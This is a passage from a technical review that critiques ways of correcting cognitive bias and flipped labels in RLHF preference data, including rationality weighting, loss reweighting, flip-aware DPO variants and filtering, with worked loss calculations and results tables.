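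The structure of CogBias may have contributed to this pattern. All the cases for one bias come from the same pair of templates, so a model can do well by learning one rule per template. One example is the test for the illusion of control, the belief that we have more influence over events than we do. It describes a business activity that succeeds half of the time and asks for the chance of success with the model in charge. Malberg and colleagues count any answer above 50 percent as biased. A model could learn to answer 50 percent whenever it sees this template without learning anything about overconfidence in other settings.

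Each scenario has five variants, so if Horter and colleagues divided the cases at random, with 80 percent for training, almost every test case has another variant of the same scenario in the training data. The 67.6 percent would then overestimate how well the model handles unfamiliar questions.

They also tested how accurate the detector has to be by adding random noise to its scores for 2,900 validation pairs and recalculating β. The noise lowered the detector's accuracy from 83 percent to 57 percent. At each noise level, they measured how far β favored the right answer, on average, in pairs the detector ranked correctly, and divided this by how far β favored the biased answer, on average, in pairs the detector ranked incorrectly. The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. Because it stayed above 1, they conclude that the method is relatively insensitive to detector errors.

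This conclusion is too strong. The test recalculated the weights but did not train any models with them, so it doesn't measure how many questions a model would get right. A ratio of 1 is also the wrong threshold when biased choices outnumber right ones three to one, because β for the right choice must then be three times as large as β for the biased choice before the right answer comes out ahead.

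The noise was also random, so its errors fall on different questions each time and can partly cancel out during training. A detector that doesn't recognise a particular bias repeats the same error. The results by type of bias, which come from models that Horter and colleagues trained, show the effect of these repeated errors.

### What counts as the right answer

Horter and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. This defense works well for the Linda question, but many questions in the two datasets are less clear.

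One BRU question describes a technology company whose employees are 35 percent engineers and 65 percent salespeople. An employee has won the company's technology innovation competition, and the task is to say which department the winner is probably from. According to Zhong and colleagues, the right answer is sales, and choosing engineering is the base rate fallacy. But the answer also depends on how likely members of each department are to win. If an engineer is more than about 1.9 times as likely to win as a salesperson, which seems plausible, the winner is probably an engineer. An annotator who worked this out would choose engineering, and a detector that follows the answer key would reduce the weight of that choice.

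CogBias has a different problem, which is that a single choice can't show whether the annotator was biased. Malberg and colleagues measure bias as the difference between answers to two versions of a question. In one example, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, and the second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent. If the answers differ, the 87 percent figure probably had an influence, but no particular share of the budget is correct. Horter and colleagues turned such cases into pairs by taking the least and most biased options according to this measure. An annotator who picks 90 percent may be anchored or may just want to spend 90 percent.

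Some cases may even label the biased and unbiased answers the wrong way round. The test for loss aversion offers a choice between a sure gain and a coin flip that either loses the same amount or wins more than twice as much. Malberg and colleagues say the coin flip is more profitable on average, but this is true only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. Suppose the sure gain is $100 and the coin flip pays $250 or loses $100. The flip is worth $75 on average, so taking the $100 is more profitable and carries no risk, yet the test treats consistently making that choice as a sign of bias.

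This does not undermine the basic finding that lowering β for the choices a detector flags can reverse what a reward model learns. But the 67.6 percent score partly measures agreement with a contestable answer key.

### The comparisons that are missing

In these experiments, the simulated annotators are wrong three times out of four, while the detector is right about four times out of five. A developer could therefore ignore the annotators' choices, label each pair with the answer that the detector rates as less biased, and train on those labels. On CogBias, about 82 percent of the labels would be right. A model trained on them might well do better than 67.6 percent, particularly since the weighted model approached the detector's accuracy only when biased choices made up no more than half of the data. Horter and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

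Choices that look biased could be worth keeping when they come from real people, because they may also reflect what those people find useful, funny or rude, which a bias detector doesn't measure. Giving the occasional biased choice a low β might preserve that information while removing the distortion. The simulated choices contain no such information, so these experiments can't show whether weighting preserves it.

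The other missing comparison is with deletion, which would discard every choice with a D above θ and train normally on the rest. Because β falls so steeply, deletion might give nearly the same results, and it would be simpler. If weighting worked better, that would be evidence that choices near the threshold are worth keeping at reduced strength.

Prompting may also reduce bias without any change to the training. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to define the relevant bias and look for it before answering, and its accuracy on BRU rose from 33.2 to 79.0 percent. Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy rose from 44.4 to 80.0 percent. A general instruction to look out for cognitive biases raised GPT-4's accuracy to 68.3 percent. These models were larger than Mistral-7B and answered the original questions with all the options, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Horter and colleagues.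 The specific instruction also requires knowing which bias to name, though GPT-4o identified the exact bias in about two thirds of the questions. Even so, a training method for reducing bias should have to outperform a simple prompt instruction.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning real preference data on four widely used datasets. One method had GPT-4o score both candidate answers and treated a choice as suspect if the rejected answer scored higher. The researchers then either deleted or reversed the suspect choices. Reversing them makes the labels match GPT-4o's judgments wherever its two scores differ, so it is close to training on GPT-4o's judgments alone.

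They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version and had a separate reward model score its answers:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect choices deleted | Suspect choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 5.30 |

Deleting choices worked better than reversing them on all four datasets, and better than leaving the data alone on three. Reversing them was worse than leaving the data alone on all four. When Yeh and Li replaced GPT-4o with a committee of six reward models and deleted the choices that a majority of the committee disputed, the score improved on all four datasets.

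GPT-4o judged general quality, with no instruction to look for cognitive bias, and some of the original labels came from language models. Yeh and Li also did not test weighting, so the table doesn't show whether a low β is better than deletion. But it suggests that a detector's judgments are a poor replacement for the original choices in ordinary preference data, even if they would probably have worked well on CogBias.

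The difference may come from the prompts. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the choices that the committee flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many vague or empty prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the choice doesn't help. Horter and colleagues' data always contains one answer marked as right, so every suspect choice looks like a mistake that a better label could fix.

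## Why a score for the scenario alone cannot change which answer wins

Horter and colleagues expected a scenario-level score to do badly, because it discounts good and bad choices alike. They tested this on BRU, the smaller of their two datasets, by adding a second number to the formula for β. This number, S, is the bias detector's estimate of how likely the situation is to produce biased choices. D is still the estimate for the particular choice, and c is the threshold previously written as θ:

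β = logistic(k × S × (c − D))

One model used both scores. A second fixed S at 1, which left only the response-level score. A third used the average of D in place of D, so β no longer depended on which answer the annotator picked.

| Score used | β for a choice | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Response level only | logistic(k(c − D)) | 54.6 |
| Both | logistic(kS(c − D)) | 50.2 |
| Scenario level only | logistic(kS(c − average D)) | 9.4 |
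| Neither | 1 | 9.9 |

Using the scenario-level score alone worked no better than using no score, and the resulting model gave the biased answer 89 percent of the time. A gap of more than 40 points is convincing even with 21 test questions.

The data don't establish Horter and colleagues' further conclusion that adding S to the response-level score made the results worse. The difference between 54.6 and 50.2 percent is less than one question, and their significance tests compare each version with the β = 1 baseline, not the versions with each other. The response-level score's 49.2 percent in the main experiment is also below the result for the two scores together.

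### Three choices against one

The collapse of the scenario-only model follows from the loss. Take one question on which three annotators picked the biased answer and one picked the unbiased answer. Let Δ be the reward gap in favor of the unbiased answer. If all four choices have the same β, their total loss is:

loss = −log logistic(βΔ) − 3 log logistic(−βΔ)

Raising Δ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two slopes cancel, which happens when logistic(βΔ) = 1/4, the share of annotators who picked the unbiased answer. Solving for the gap gives:

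Δ = −ln 3 / β

At β = 1, Δ is −1.10. At β = 0.5 it is −2.20, and at β = 0.1 it is about −11. So the wrong answer still wins, and a lower β makes it win by more. This happens because a low β means inferring a large hidden difference from even a narrow majority. That inference is sound when the errors are random, but it exaggerates the mistake when they all point the same way.

Now let β differ between the two sides. Suppose n annotators picked the unbiased answer, each with rationality β₁, and m picked the biased answer, each with rationality β₂. At Δ = 0 the logistic function equals one half for everyone, so each choice pulls on the gap with a force of β/2. The loss has a single minimum, and it lies on the positive side exactly when nβ₁ is greater than mβ₂. In other words, the unbiased answer wins when:

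β₁ / β₂ > m / n

A score for the scenario alone gives every choice in that scenario the same β. The ratio on the left side is then 1, so the answer with more votes wins, however accurate the score is. If β is instead 1 for the unbiased choice and 0.05 for each of the three biased ones, the ratio is 20 and the unbiased answer wins, with Δ at about +2.45.

The random-β baseline on CogBias collapsed along with the fixed-β ones. It was in effect a scenario-level score with no information in it, but even a score that identified the riskiest questions perfectly would have left the same three-to-one majorities unchanged.

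The larger gap at low β also makes little difference to the finished language model. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with images, proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number doesn't change the result. In a group of six biased and two unbiased answers, each biased answer gets +0.58 and each unbiased one gets −1.73, whether the reward gap is 1.1 or 11. This would explain why the fixed-β models all ended up with about the same results. The size of the gap still matters somewhat in groups that contain an unusable reply, because of the format bonus.

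### Lowering β and weighting the loss

A weight on the loss doesn't exaggerate the gap in this way. A common weight of 0.5 on all four choices halves the total loss at every value of Δ, so the minimum stays at −1.10. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the general formula for DPO, where Δ is the implicit reward gap:

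Δ = ln(unbiased share / biased share) + ln(weight on unbiased choices / weight on biased choices)

A common weight cancels out of the second term. With weights of 1 and 0.05, the formula gives −1.10 + 3.00, or about +1.90. The condition for reversing the winner is therefore the same as for β, but the resulting gap is smaller. As Δ grows, the model gives a biased choice a lower probability, and with a loss weight that choice pulls Δ back harder. With β at 0.05, the probability stays close to 50% even when Δ is large, so the pull hardly increases.

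| Treatment of the four choices | Δ |
|---|---|
| β = 1 for all | −1.10 |
| β = 0.5 for all | −2.20 |
| β = 1 for all, loss multiplied by 0.5 | −1.10 |
| β = 1 for the unbiased choice, 0.05 for the biased ones | +2.45 |
| Loss weight of 1 for the unbiased choice, 0.05 for the biased ones | +1.90 |
| All four deleted | Depends on other prompts |

In research on classifiers with unreliable labels, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) similarly note in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that weights that depend only on the input don't change which scoring function is optimal. They also prove that random label reversals preserve the right winner for an input as long as fewer than half of its labels flip. If 90 percent of careful annotators would pick answer A, A keeps its majority when errors reverse one choice in five, but loses with 42 percent when they reverse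 three in five. A scenario-level weight isn't needed for A to win in the first case and can't make A win in the second.

A score for the scenario can change which answer wins only if it falls low enough to reverse the votes. The model Luo and colleagues use gives each comparison a reliability between 0 and 1, the probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. At 0.5 the choice carries no information, and below 0.5 it counts as evidence for the other answer. If all four choices in the example had a reliability of 0.2, the best fit would be Δ = +2.40, which favors the correct answer. The one correct choice would count as evidence for the wrong answer, but the other three would outweigh it. Setting the reliability this low requires knowing that most people get this particular question wrong, and a developer who knows that usually knows the right answer too.

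### Discarding the whole scenario

Filtering on a scenario-level score would delete all four choices, including the correct one. With no term for this pair in the loss, the reward model would have to score the two answers using what it learned from other prompts. It might prefer the statement that Linda is a feminist bank teller because that statement is longer, and *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* points out that reward models often put too much weight on length. It might instead learn to prefer the shorter statement if the remaining data included easier probability questions that annotators got right.

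Horter and colleagues object to discarding scenarios, since people who avoid a common mistake provide especially useful information. Discarding a scenario does the most harm when many people avoid the mistake. Charness and colleagues paid students for correct answers, and most of them got the Linda question right. A filter that removed the question because of its reputation for misleading people would have deleted mostly correct answers.

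Even so, when most of the choices on a question are wrong, discarding them can be much better than keeping them all at a low common β. Zhong and colleagues designed every BRU question around a particular bias, so a filter that caught all of these questions would have left no training data. The model would have stayed at its untrained score of about 41 percent on BRU, far above the 9.4 percent that the scenario-only version reached after training.

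An untrained model therefore also roughly approximates the result of discarding everything. The response-level method clearly beat the untrained model on CogBias. This is some evidence for keeping these scenarios, but the improvement may have come more from the detector than from the correct choices.

Some evidence suggests that developers can delete many prompts with little loss in performance. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 61,000 prompts by difficulty, based on the average score a reward model gave ten sampled answers. They then trained language models with DPO on different parts of the set. Tulu, a version of Llama, had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the hardest quarter, compared with an average of 29.5 percent when trained on equally large samples of easier prompts. Removing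 the hardest quarter from the full set slightly improved both Tulu and a Mistral model, and reduced the computation by a quarter.

The benefit may not carry over to stronger models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached practically the same score with the hard prompts (34.3 percent) as with the easier ones (34.8 percent). A reward model chose the preferred answers in all these experiments, so "hard" means the language model wrote poor answers, not that people judged them badly. The study shows that removing a quarter of the prompts can be harmless, but it doesn't test whether removing bias-prone prompts reduces bias.

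*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding items that most annotators answer inconsistently, mainly when the problems are confined to items or annotators that developers can identify. It acknowledges that this may remove valid information along with the noise. Excluding items is reasonable for a few badly designed questions in a large dataset. It is less reasonable for something like medical advice, where a filter might remove most of the examples on a difficult topic.

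### Shifting influence between prompts

The calculation with four choices assumes that the reward model can set Δ for each question independently. Real reward models apply what they learn on one prompt to others, so giving some prompts less weight can change which answer wins on all of them.

Suppose a reward model can learn only one number, v, the extra reward for a vivid answer over a plain one. Annotators make 100 choices on ordinary prompts and pick the vivid answer 30 times. They also make 200 choices on bias-prone prompts, where the plain answer is better, but pick the vivid one 150 times. Vivid answers win 180 of the 300 choices, so v = ln(180/120), or about +0.41, and the model prefers vivid answers everywhere. If the bias-prone choices get a loss weight of 0.1, the totals become 45 for vivid and 75 for plain, and v falls to about −0.51. Lowering β to 0.1 on those prompts instead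 gives about −0.61. In both cases, the model prefers plain answers everywhere, including on the bias-prone prompts, where most choices were wrong.

A scenario-level score helps here because what the model learns from the ordinary prompts is also correct for the bias-prone ones. If people really did want vivid answers on the bias-prone prompts, the score would do harm, because the model would apply what it learned from the ordinary prompts where it doesn't hold.

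The benefit should be smaller for a more flexible model. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin et al., 2023) studied this for kernel ridge regression, a method of fitting curves. With enough data, weights on the inputs make no difference to the result if the model can represent the true function. If it can't, it settles on the best approximation for the inputs with the most weight. The one-number reward model is an extreme example of the second case, because no single v fits both kinds of prompt. A reward model with billions of parameters could learn that people choose differently on the two kinds, and it would then reproduce the bias on the bias-prone prompts.

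Weights on the loss may also lose their effect during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that they influence deep neural networks early on, but that the effect fades over repeated passes through the data if the network can classify every training example correctly. A reward model can't do that when annotators disagree about the same pair, since any ranking contradicts someone. When each pair has only one recorded choice, the model might fit them all, and a low weight might then only delay learning the biased choice. Training for only a few passes should preserve more of the effect.

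Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) improved accuracy on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of images with naturally occurring label errors, by training classifiers to allow for noise that varies by input (*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*). This result is encouraging for scenario-level scores on mixed data, though errors in image labels may have little in common with cognitive biases.

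A scenario-level score can also be useful after the reward model has been fitted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests treating reward estimates as more uncertain for items with inconsistent answers, and making the reinforcement learning step more cautious about them. The wrong answer would still have the higher reward, but the language model would learn less from it. With GRPO, scaling down the rewards on a risky question wouldn't achieve this, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the scaling. Developers would have to scale down the advantages that GRPO calculates with that division instead.

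### A cleaner test

The ablation didn't test any of these uses. BRU contains no ordinary prompts, so there was nowhere better to shift influence to. The formula is also a poor test of scenario weighting, because S multiplies the response-level term instead of discounting risky scenarios. With the CogBias settings, k = 30 and c = 0.4, it gives these values:

| S | β when D = 0.3 | β when D = 0.5 | Ratio |
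|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 |

A choice that looks unbiased gets a higher β in a risky scenario than in a safe one. When S is 0, every choice gets a β of 0.5, even if neither the scenario nor the choice is suspicious. Since S can't exceed 1, including it can only weaken the contrast between biased and unbiased choices. In this example, the unbiased choice can't overturn a three-to-one majority if S is below about 0.37. That could explain a lower score for the version with both, if the difference is real.

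In the scenario-only version, fixing D at its average also makes the direction of S's effect depend on whether that average is above or below c. At k = 100, the setting for the main BRU experiment, if the average is 0.01 above c, β falls from 0.38 to 0.27 as S rises from 0.5 to 1. If the average is 0.01 below c, β rises from 0.62 to 0.73 instead, so riskier scenarios get more influence rather than less.

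A proper test would mix ordinary and bias-prone prompts. CogBias already contains suitable pairs, because Malberg and colleagues wrote two versions of each test that differ only in the part that triggers the bias. If different people judged the two versions of the anchoring test, the choices on the version without the anchor would show what annotators prefer when no number is influencing them, so the researchers wouldn't need to decide which budget is correct.

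The detector would calculate S from the prompt and the two answers, without seeing the annotator's choice. Researchers could then compare reward models trained on the same choices in six ways:

- with β = 1 throughout
- with a lower loss weight where S is high
- with a lower β where S is high
- without the scenarios where S is high
- without an equal number of scenarios picked at random
- with the response-level score

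Removing scenarios at random would show whether any gain comes from deleting the risky ones or just from training on less data. The test should include many questions, with both ordinary and bias-prone prompts, because a method might improve results on one kind at the expense of the other. With 2,900 questions, Horter and colleagues could measure the improvement on CogBias to within about 2 points, precise enough to detect a difference like the one between 54.6 and 50.2 percent. Each method would need several training runs to separate its effect from chance variation.

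## Correcting or discarding choices that were probably recorded the wrong way round

Developers can also ask whether the annotator behind a suspect choice really preferred the other answer and, if so, reverse the record or drop it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *When Human Preferences Flip*, with a method called Flipping-Aware DPO. They assume that each annotator first forms a true preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that something such as distraction sometimes reverses it before it reaches the dataset.

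This describes a misclick better than it describes the Linda problem, where most students really did think B was more probable. The method can still cover biases if "true preference" means what the person would have chosen without the bias.

### A flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues give every pair of answers a flip probability, ε. They compute it with a logistic regression on the answers' length, perplexity (how unexpected the language model finds the text) and implicit rewards. For each of these, the regression uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. Swapping the answers changes neither number, so ε is a scenario-level score, the same whether an annotator picks A or B.

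Let p be the probability, according to the model in training, that the chosen answer is the one people truly prefer. The dataset can end up with this choice in two ways. Either the annotator preferred the chosen answer and the record is faithful, or the annotator preferred the other answer and the record is reversed:

P(recorded choice) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With ε = 0 it is the ordinary DPO loss.

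### From the pair to the single choice

Bayes' rule turns ε into a verdict on the particular choice:

P(reversed, given the recorded choice) = ε(1 − p) / ((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

Suppose ε = 0.3. If the model gives the chosen answer p = 0.9, the chance of a reversal is 0.03/0.66, or about 5 percent. If p = 0.1, the chance is 0.27/0.34, or about 79 percent. A choice is more likely reversed than faithful whenever p is lower than ε. When two annotators disagree about the same pair, one choice can therefore be classed as probably faithful and the other as probably reversed, solely because of the model's prediction.

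Each choice affects training in proportion to how much it should change the model's estimate, p, that the chosen answer is better. With ε = 0.3 and p = 0.1, the choice raises that probability from 10 to 21 percent, so the push on the reward gap is 0.11. Ordinary DPO assumes the choice is correct, so its push is 0.90. The table gives the push for other values, with negative numbers for a push towards the rejected answer.

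| ε | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.07 |

When ε, the probability that a choice was recorded the wrong way round, is 0.5, the record gives no information about which response the annotator preferred, so it has no influence on training. Above 0.5, a recorded choice of A is evidence that the annotator preferred B, and training raises B's reward relative to A's.

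When ε, the assumed rate of flipped labels, is below 0.5, the method never reverses a recorded choice. Even a choice with a 79 percent chance of being wrong pushes the reward model slightly towards the recorded answer, because the choice is still weak evidence for that answer. The majority therefore wins on an isolated question, as it does with other scenario-level scores. If three of four annotators pick the wrong answer, the best-fitting reward gap between the right and wrong answers is −2.40 when ε = 0.2, compared with −1.10 when ε = 0. The correction makes the mistake worse unless ε is above 0.5.

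### Reversals that follow a pattern

To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40 percent of the labels in two datasets. That is at the top of the 20 to 40 percent range that Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give for the share of preference pairs that disagree with a reference judgment. Xu and colleagues then measured how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the better answer, using test pairs with no added reversals. These are the results with 40 percent reversed:

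| Model and dataset | Ordinary DPO (%) | Best competing method (%) | Flipping-Aware DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 |

The gains are large, but the reversals were unusually easy to find. Xu and colleagues generated them with a logistic model of the same family as the one they later fitted. The model computed each pair's flip probability from the features described above, and they reversed every pair with a probability of at least 0.8. The errors therefore filled one region of the feature space, and a method that locates this region can recover almost all the original labels. On UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B was more accurate with 40 percent of the labels reversed than with 10 percent (67.2).

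Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by giving the fitted model only the lengths of the answers, which they describe as a realistic mismatch between the estimate and the true cause of the errors. Real biases could be much harder to detect from length. For example, the two statements about Linda are short and differ by a few words, like those in thousands of harmless pairs, so a length-based ε would be about the same for all of them.

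Every choice in the affected region of the experiment was wrong, which is closer to a systematic bias than to random errors. Ordinary DPO could not recover from them.

The effect on the models' answers was smaller. After ordinary DPO on the reversed UltraFeedback data, Pythia-1B's implicit reward was about as accurate as guessing, but its answers still beat those of the model before preference training 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent when Xu and colleagues added no reversals. With Flipping-Aware DPO, the win rate on the reversed data was 69.8 percent. Without added reversals, Flipping-Aware DPO raised accuracy from 68.2 to 73.1 percent but left the win rate at about 67 percent, so the evidence that it helps with natural errors is limited to accuracy.

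### Inferring which labels are correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same Bayes calculation but take ε from the annotator instead of the pair. Each annotator has a reliability η, the share of that person's labels that are correct, and ε is 1 − η. Neither η nor the model's preferences are known at the start, so they estimate both by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

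1. Given the current model and the current η, calculate the probability w that each label is correct.
2. Train the model on each label as if it were a fraction w of a vote for the chosen answer and 1 − w of a vote for the rejected one. Then move η towards the annotator's average w.

For DPO, the push on the reward gap in the second step is w − p, the same as in Flipping-Aware DPO when ε is the same. The two methods differ only in how they estimate ε.

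In the main experiments the datasets did not identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person. Every pair then has the same ε, and only the model's predictions can make one label more suspect than another. They started η at 0.9, so at first the method treats a choice as more likely wrong than right only if the model gives it less than a 10 percent chance of being right.

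The method gave one label a 3.7 percent probability of being correct. The prompt asked for the topic of a text about a Korean film, as a single number and nothing else. Both answers began with the correct number, but the rejected one added a short explanation, while the chosen one went on to invent and solve a series of unrelated problems. The low probability therefore seems reasonable. Cao and colleagues say that training changes direction on such labels, but while η is above 0.5 the net effect is still a very weak push towards the chosen answer, so in practice the method ignores them.

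Cao and colleagues added this procedure to four training methods, including DPO, on two models. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all eight combinations, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B with DPO, from 28.5 to 35.5 percent, but it depended on the settings. Other starting values of η gave 30.9 to 31.4 percent, and other speeds for updating η gave 30.1 to 33.4 percent. All of these beat ordinary DPO, but a developer who can't tune the settings on the benchmark should expect a gain of less than seven points.

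They also tested the method on MultiPref, which does identify its annotators. The win rate rose from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for Mistral-7B and from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for Llama-3-8B. This is better evidence about human judgments, although here the method also relies on a trust score for each annotator.

Luo and colleagues go further and reverse a label completely when the model's prediction contradicts it strongly enough. When they deliberately reversed 10 to 30 percent of the labels, their model's win rate did not fall as that share grew, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. Undoing the added reversals could at best have restored the original labels, so the method must also have corrected some of those labels or reduced their influence.

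They also prove that finding every reversal from one label per pair is possible only if the reward gaps grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 10,000 pairs, every gap would have to exceed 9 points, and careful annotators would almost never disagree about pairs that far apart. Real datasets contain many closer pairs, so some mistaken corrections are unavoidable.

### Deleting pairs instead

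Developers who delete a suspect pair don't have to decide what the annotator really meant. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on all the data and use it to calculate each pair's preference difference (PD), the absolute difference between the rewards for the two responses. They then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the highest PD.

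A single label overstates the evidence. If 60 percent of people prefer A, an ideal loss would count A as 0.6 of a vote and B as 0.4, but one annotator's pick gives one of them a full vote. The discrepancy is smallest when nearly everyone agrees. Collecting more labels per pair would reduce it, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the split to within 10 percentage points could take as many as 97 labels.

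They tested the filter on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen answers:

| Model | All data: win rate (%) | Random subset (%) | Highest PD (%) | Share kept by the PD filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50 |

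These are the best results from several subset sizes, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. The filter made the reward models more confident, with larger reward gaps, but not noticeably better at predicting the test labels. Larger gaps have much the same effect as a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could explain part of the improvement.

PD cannot identify reversed choices because it ignores the sign of the gap, so a choice that the reward model strongly contradicts scores as high as one it strongly supports. The filter removes close calls, which helps only if the errors are concentrated there. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled experiment. They used one reward model as the standard of truth, added errors, and kept only the pairs that this model separated clearly. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, this improved the results when errors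 were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help when reversals were spread evenly over all pairs, because the share of wrong labels was the same after filtering as before.

Shared mistakes pass the filter even more easily. A reward model fitted to the Linda votes scores the wrong statement about 1.7 points higher than the right one. The average PD in Lin and colleagues' full training sets was between 1.1 and 1.3, so the filter would probably keep the Linda question while removing many harmless close calls.

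In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight publicly available reward models to look for errors in Anthropic's data. All eight scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in 7 percent of the choices, and five to seven did so in another 19 percent. In one of the unanimous cases, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator chose an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and some toys.

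Three people then reviewed 160 examples and explained their judgments. When they agreed that a label disputed by every reward model was wrong, the cause was a plain mistake 64 percent of the time. Many other disputed pairs had two bad answers, particularly in conversations about harmful topics. Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the choices that every reward model disputed, deleted the harmlessness pairs on which one to three reward models agreed with the annotator, and kept everything else. This reversed about 7 percent of the choices and deleted 8 percent, producing a dataset called HH-Clean.

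GPT-4o compared answers from a model trained on HH-Clean with answers from one trained on the original data, and judged the HH-Clean model's answers at least as good for 77 of 100 prompts. That figure includes ties, so two equally good models could score above 50. Yeh and colleagues also report that the new model predicted 83 percent of preferences correctly and the old one 72 percent, but each model had its own test set. The cleaned test set was probably easier, because it no longer contained the choices that the reward models disagreed with most.

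Yeh and Li later compared deleting the choices that a majority of outside reward models disputed with deleting those that had the lowest reward gap according to models trained on the same data. The first method led to a higher average reward on all four datasets, and GPT-4o's comparisons of the answers also favored it on all but UltraFeedback. The second method can identify reversals because it uses the sign of the gap, but its reward models have already learned from the reversed choices.

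In the benchmark's tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the choices that a majority of the committee disputed raised the average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while deleting only those that the whole committee disputed lowered it to 3.3. The second set is part of the first, so it is hard to see why removing it alone would lower the reward so much. As Yeh and Li acknowledge, nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so they can't measure how many good choices each method discards.

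### When most annotators share the mistake

Using the reward model's own predictions to identify wrong labels can preserve a bias that most annotators share. The model learns the majority's view first, and labels from annotators who avoided the bias then look like errors.

Suppose a model has learned from the Linda votes that people prefer B with probability 0.85. With ε = 0.3, Bayes' rule gives each choice of B a 7 percent chance of being reversed and each choice of A a 71 percent chance. Further training makes this worse by pushing the model towards certainty that people prefer B. Certainty fits the data best because a 30 percent error rate would produce 30 percent A votes even if everyone preferred B, and the data contain only 15 percent. Once the model is certain, it gives every choice of A a 100 percent chance of being reversed.

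Estimating ε from the votes doesn't solve the problem, because several explanations fit equally well:

- No labels are reversed, and 85 percent of people prefer B.
- Everyone prefers B, and 15 percent of labels are reversed.
- Everyone prefers A, and 85 percent of labels are reversed.

Only outside information or the starting point of training can determine whether the labels should be trusted or reversed. Luo and colleagues point out that their objective stays the same if every preference and every reliability is reversed, so they start from an ordinary DPO model to make training settle on the version that trusts the labels. Xu and colleagues also begin with ordinary DPO. In an experiment with 20 percent of labels reversed, this warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85 percent to 97–99 percent. The warm-up helps because most of the data is correct, so the model learns mostly correct preferences.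 If most of the data shared a bias, the model would learn that bias instead.

The mathematical guarantees also rely on models or estimates that are already at least partly correct. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip probabilities converge to the right values if the preferences are right. Luo and colleagues require an initial model that already points in the correct direction. Cao and colleagues assume perfectly calibrated preferences, and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to incorrect labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns more generally that methods based on estimated flip rates can be brittle in reward modeling.

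*PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a related correction method and tests it directly for self-confirmation. With 20 percent of labels reversed, the method gave the reversed pairs an average flip probability of 0.47 and the others 0.20. A reversed pair scored higher than an untouched one about 73 percent of the time. On 8,000 pairs without added errors, the flip probabilities also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the label. The method therefore finds real information about errors, but untouched pairs still account for more than 60 percent of the total flip probability because there are four times as many of them. Some of their labels may have been wrong to begin with.

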